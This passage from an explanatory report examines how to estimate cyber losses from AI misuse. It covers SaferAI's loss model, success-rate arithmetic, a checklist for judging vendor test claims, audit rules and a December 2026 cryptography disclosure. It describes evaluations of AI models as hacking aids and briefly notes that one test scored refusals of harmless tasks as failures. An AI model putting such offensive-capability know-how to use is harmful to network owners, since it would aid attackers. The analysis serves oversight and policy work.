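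The method relies partly on Google's observations of how known government-linked groups use Gemini, so it may miss attackers who prefer other models. Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining the results into a "cost differential score", but their main results are success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings, with no figures in hours or dollars. The tested model could run only 30 commands per attempt, so its failures are weak evidence about what a patient attacker could have done with it.

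### SaferAI's estimates in dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate yearly losses in dollars. The lead authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, and others at companies and research institutes including Cisco, Irregular and RAND. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

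Their formula multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the loss per success. The first two make up N in the formula above, and the chance of success covers *a*, *s* and *u* together. They calculate it by splitting the attack into steps from MITRE's catalogue and multiplying the chances of getting through each one:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

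Here sᵢ means that the attacker completes step *i*, and B is the hardest benchmark task that the attacker's agent can solve. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time. With a 95% chance at each step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI. They used historical figures from security companies, police forces and government agencies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had one expert review each model. No experiment has measured how an agent's benchmark score would change each factor, so they then asked people to estimate it.

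Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then make them again. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value they were shown, apparently because they overlooked it. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

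Claude also made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Its estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a loss, were often lower, by as much as 70%. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the loss per success are each 70% lower than the human experts', their product is 97% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts', and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

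Murray and colleagues combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible losses. For the human experts, a few very high values pulled the average above the range containing the middle half of the results, so the average alone would be a misleading summary.

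In seven of the nine scenarios, modelled expected losses were higher with the AI available in October 2025. They were lower in the other two, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One possible reason, given in the responses Claude generated for simulated experts, is that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall comes from the method, because those responses also gave narrower ranges than the historical data, which removed some of the unlikely, very large losses from the average.

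The largest estimated increase was for phishing by amateurs. That increase is plausible because models write personalised emails well, but the estimates are based on two benchmarks that don't test deception, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards). Cybench scores can also be a poor guide to performance on real networks, as the university trial showed.

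Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates assume that attackers have the model without safeguards and that defences do not improve. The work is more useful for showing where experts disagree. The experts differed much more over the number of attackers and the size of losses than over the chance of success, which suggests that another hacking benchmark would not settle the biggest disagreements.

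### When no catastrophe follows

The lack of a catastrophe after the release of GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence against the warnings the more often people expected catastrophes to happen. People who doubt the warnings sometimes cite it without making these estimates.

If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At one a year, the chance of two months without one is e^(−1/6), or about 85%. The table also includes the chance for eight months, roughly the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to early December 2026.

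| Assumed average rate | Chance of none in two months | Chance of none in eight months | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| One a year | 85% | 51% | 14% |
| One a month | 14% | 0.03% | practically 0% |

Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that strong models add no catastrophes and that they add one a year. After two months without a catastrophe, that person should be 54% confident that the models add none, and after eight months, 66% confident. Quiet months are strong evidence against a prediction of monthly disasters, but evidence against rarer events accumulates slowly.

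The calculation assumes a constant rate, which favors the doubters. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and the best models were not open to everyone during those eight months. Intruders may also stay hidden, so a month with no reported attacks may still have had some. On the other side, if someone predicts a 90% chance of catastrophe within a year, two years in a row, and none happens, their forecasts gave that outcome only a 1% chance.

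Data on smaller losses would resolve the question sooner. If a release were correctly predicted to add an average of ten serious break-ins a month, the chance of two months without any would be about one in 500 million. Investigators would still have to work out which break-ins the new model had caused, and the incident counts in earlier sections mostly don't show this.

### Checking a claim

A reader who meets a new announcement can rarely fill in all five factors. It is usually possible to find out what the company measured, though, and these questions cover most of it:

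| Question | How the answer affects the estimate |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test, and who paid for it? | A developer that tests its own model can choose which results to publish. |
| How many attempts did the tester make, including failures? | Nobody can calculate a success rate without this number, and a score for the best of 16 attempts does not give the chance for one. |
| What did people do? | If an expert chose the target or finished the exploit, only attackers who have such an expert can repeat the result. |
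| What did the whole effort cost, including failed runs? | The cost determines how many attackers can try and how often. |
| Which defences were on, and was anyone watching? | A test on an unwatched network leaves *u* unknown. |
| What did older tools achieve with the same money? | Without this comparison, extra spending can look like extra skill. |
| Has anyone outside the company repeated the result? | Outsiders may find a faulty measurement, as they did with Sakana's. |

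The answers should go into the formula as ranges. For example, AISI's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate between 7% and 65%. If an attacker's chance of getting access is between 1% and 10%, 1,000 attempts would produce between fewer than one and 65 network takeovers if no defender intervened. The extremes are unlikely, because both factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges, but the range is still better than a single confident figure.

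Testing a model cannot measure N or L. AI providers know how many accounts they ban for hacking, and they could publish that number each quarter along with any changes in their detection methods. Victims and their insurers know the losses. If they gave a public body the date, cost and method of entry for each attack, researchers could compare the years before and after a new model appeared, even if nobody could tell which attacks had used it.

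### Reporting standards, access and audits

Several groups have written rules for the parts of a test that testers control. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, asks developers to explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests, but the same questions apply to hacking. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when an outside body tests a model. Following these standards makes a result easier to interpret, but it doesn't ensure that the result is representative, because a developer could follow both and still choose an unrealistically easy target.

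Governments are also trying to agree on testing methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from several countries tested agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking. The institutes say their main purpose was to learn how to run such tests, not to produce scores. In the fraud and leak tests, they counted refusing a harmless task as a failure, and recorded a run as neither pass nor fail if a technical fault made it impossible to judge. These choices stop an agent that does nothing from looking safe. The tools in those tests were simulated, which protected outsiders but made the tasks less realistic.

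Outside testers also need to be able to tell the public what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used internal company data to assess how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have METR's conclusion without most of the best reasons for it. The same disclosure problem applies to tests of hacking. The published version still included METR's criticism that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

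Such reviews are about to become more common. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This implements a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without standards to check against.

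An auditor with good access could confirm how many attempts a company made, how much its staff helped and whether it left out bad results. That would answer several of the questions in the table. But an auditor inside an AI company cannot see attackers who use other models or count what victims lost.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret and proves who sent a message. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement is unusually hard to check because it does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public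 and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

Governments had already confirmed that there was a problem with cryptography now in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum algorithms. It said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting current cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

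These confirmations make it very hard to dismiss the discovery as marketing, since neither agency sells AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are also acting as if they believe their own warning. They are moving their systems to the new algorithms by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which costs money and takes engineers' time.

It is less clear how many people have independently checked the result. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, but did not say how anyone had verified it. The British confirmation may therefore depend partly on the American one. If the two companies found the same weakness, their discoveries would support each other, but it is unclear from the statement whether they did.

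Other reactions add little. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), in which eight companies backed the US guidance, does not mention a discovery. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". According to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), he then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Academic cryptographers have mostly stayed silent. Soghoian writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

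The companies have not said how many problems their models tried, what the search cost or how much people helped. According to the statement, researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, so a model may have worked alone or an expert may have used one as an assistant. Whitehouse's word "new" suggests that the models contributed something earlier tools had not, although a cheaper model might have found the same weaknesses with the same help.

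Anthropic had disclosed much more in July about weaknesses that were less dangerous. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone could check that the code recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to verify, because it sped up an attack that is still impractical to run. A computer-checked proof can help here, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

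The December discovery could in principle be tested without publishing the method. An outsider could create a key pair, give the companies the public key and ask them to derive the private one. But the test would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it would work only if the attack is already practical. Secrecy is reasonable here, although it leaves the public relying on the agencies' word.

Outsiders have tried to guess the algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Many websites and messaging apps use these curves to agree on secret keys. Valsorda is an experienced cryptography engineer, but this is an inference, and the joint statement doesn't confirm it or rule it out.

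The evidence so far gives a rough idea of some factors in the formula and almost none of others. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, so N may be limited to a few governments. Those governments may already have the access they need, because the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted messages to read later. If the weakness lets them decrypt those messages, *u* would be close to 100%, since they would do it on their own computers, out of sight of any victim's security team. Post-quantum encryption already reduces the potential loss, as Whitehouse said it protects about 70% of British internet traffic. But share of traffic is a poor measure of importance, so the remaining 30% could still include some of the most valuable secrets.

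The most important missing figure is the cost of breaking a single key. An intelligence agency would save a $10 million attack for a few important targets, but criminals could eventually afford one that cost $100. Whitehouse's remarks suggest a high cost, but he gave no figure, and a better method or cheaper computers could lower it. Switching to new algorithms will protect future messages but not those that someone has already recorded.
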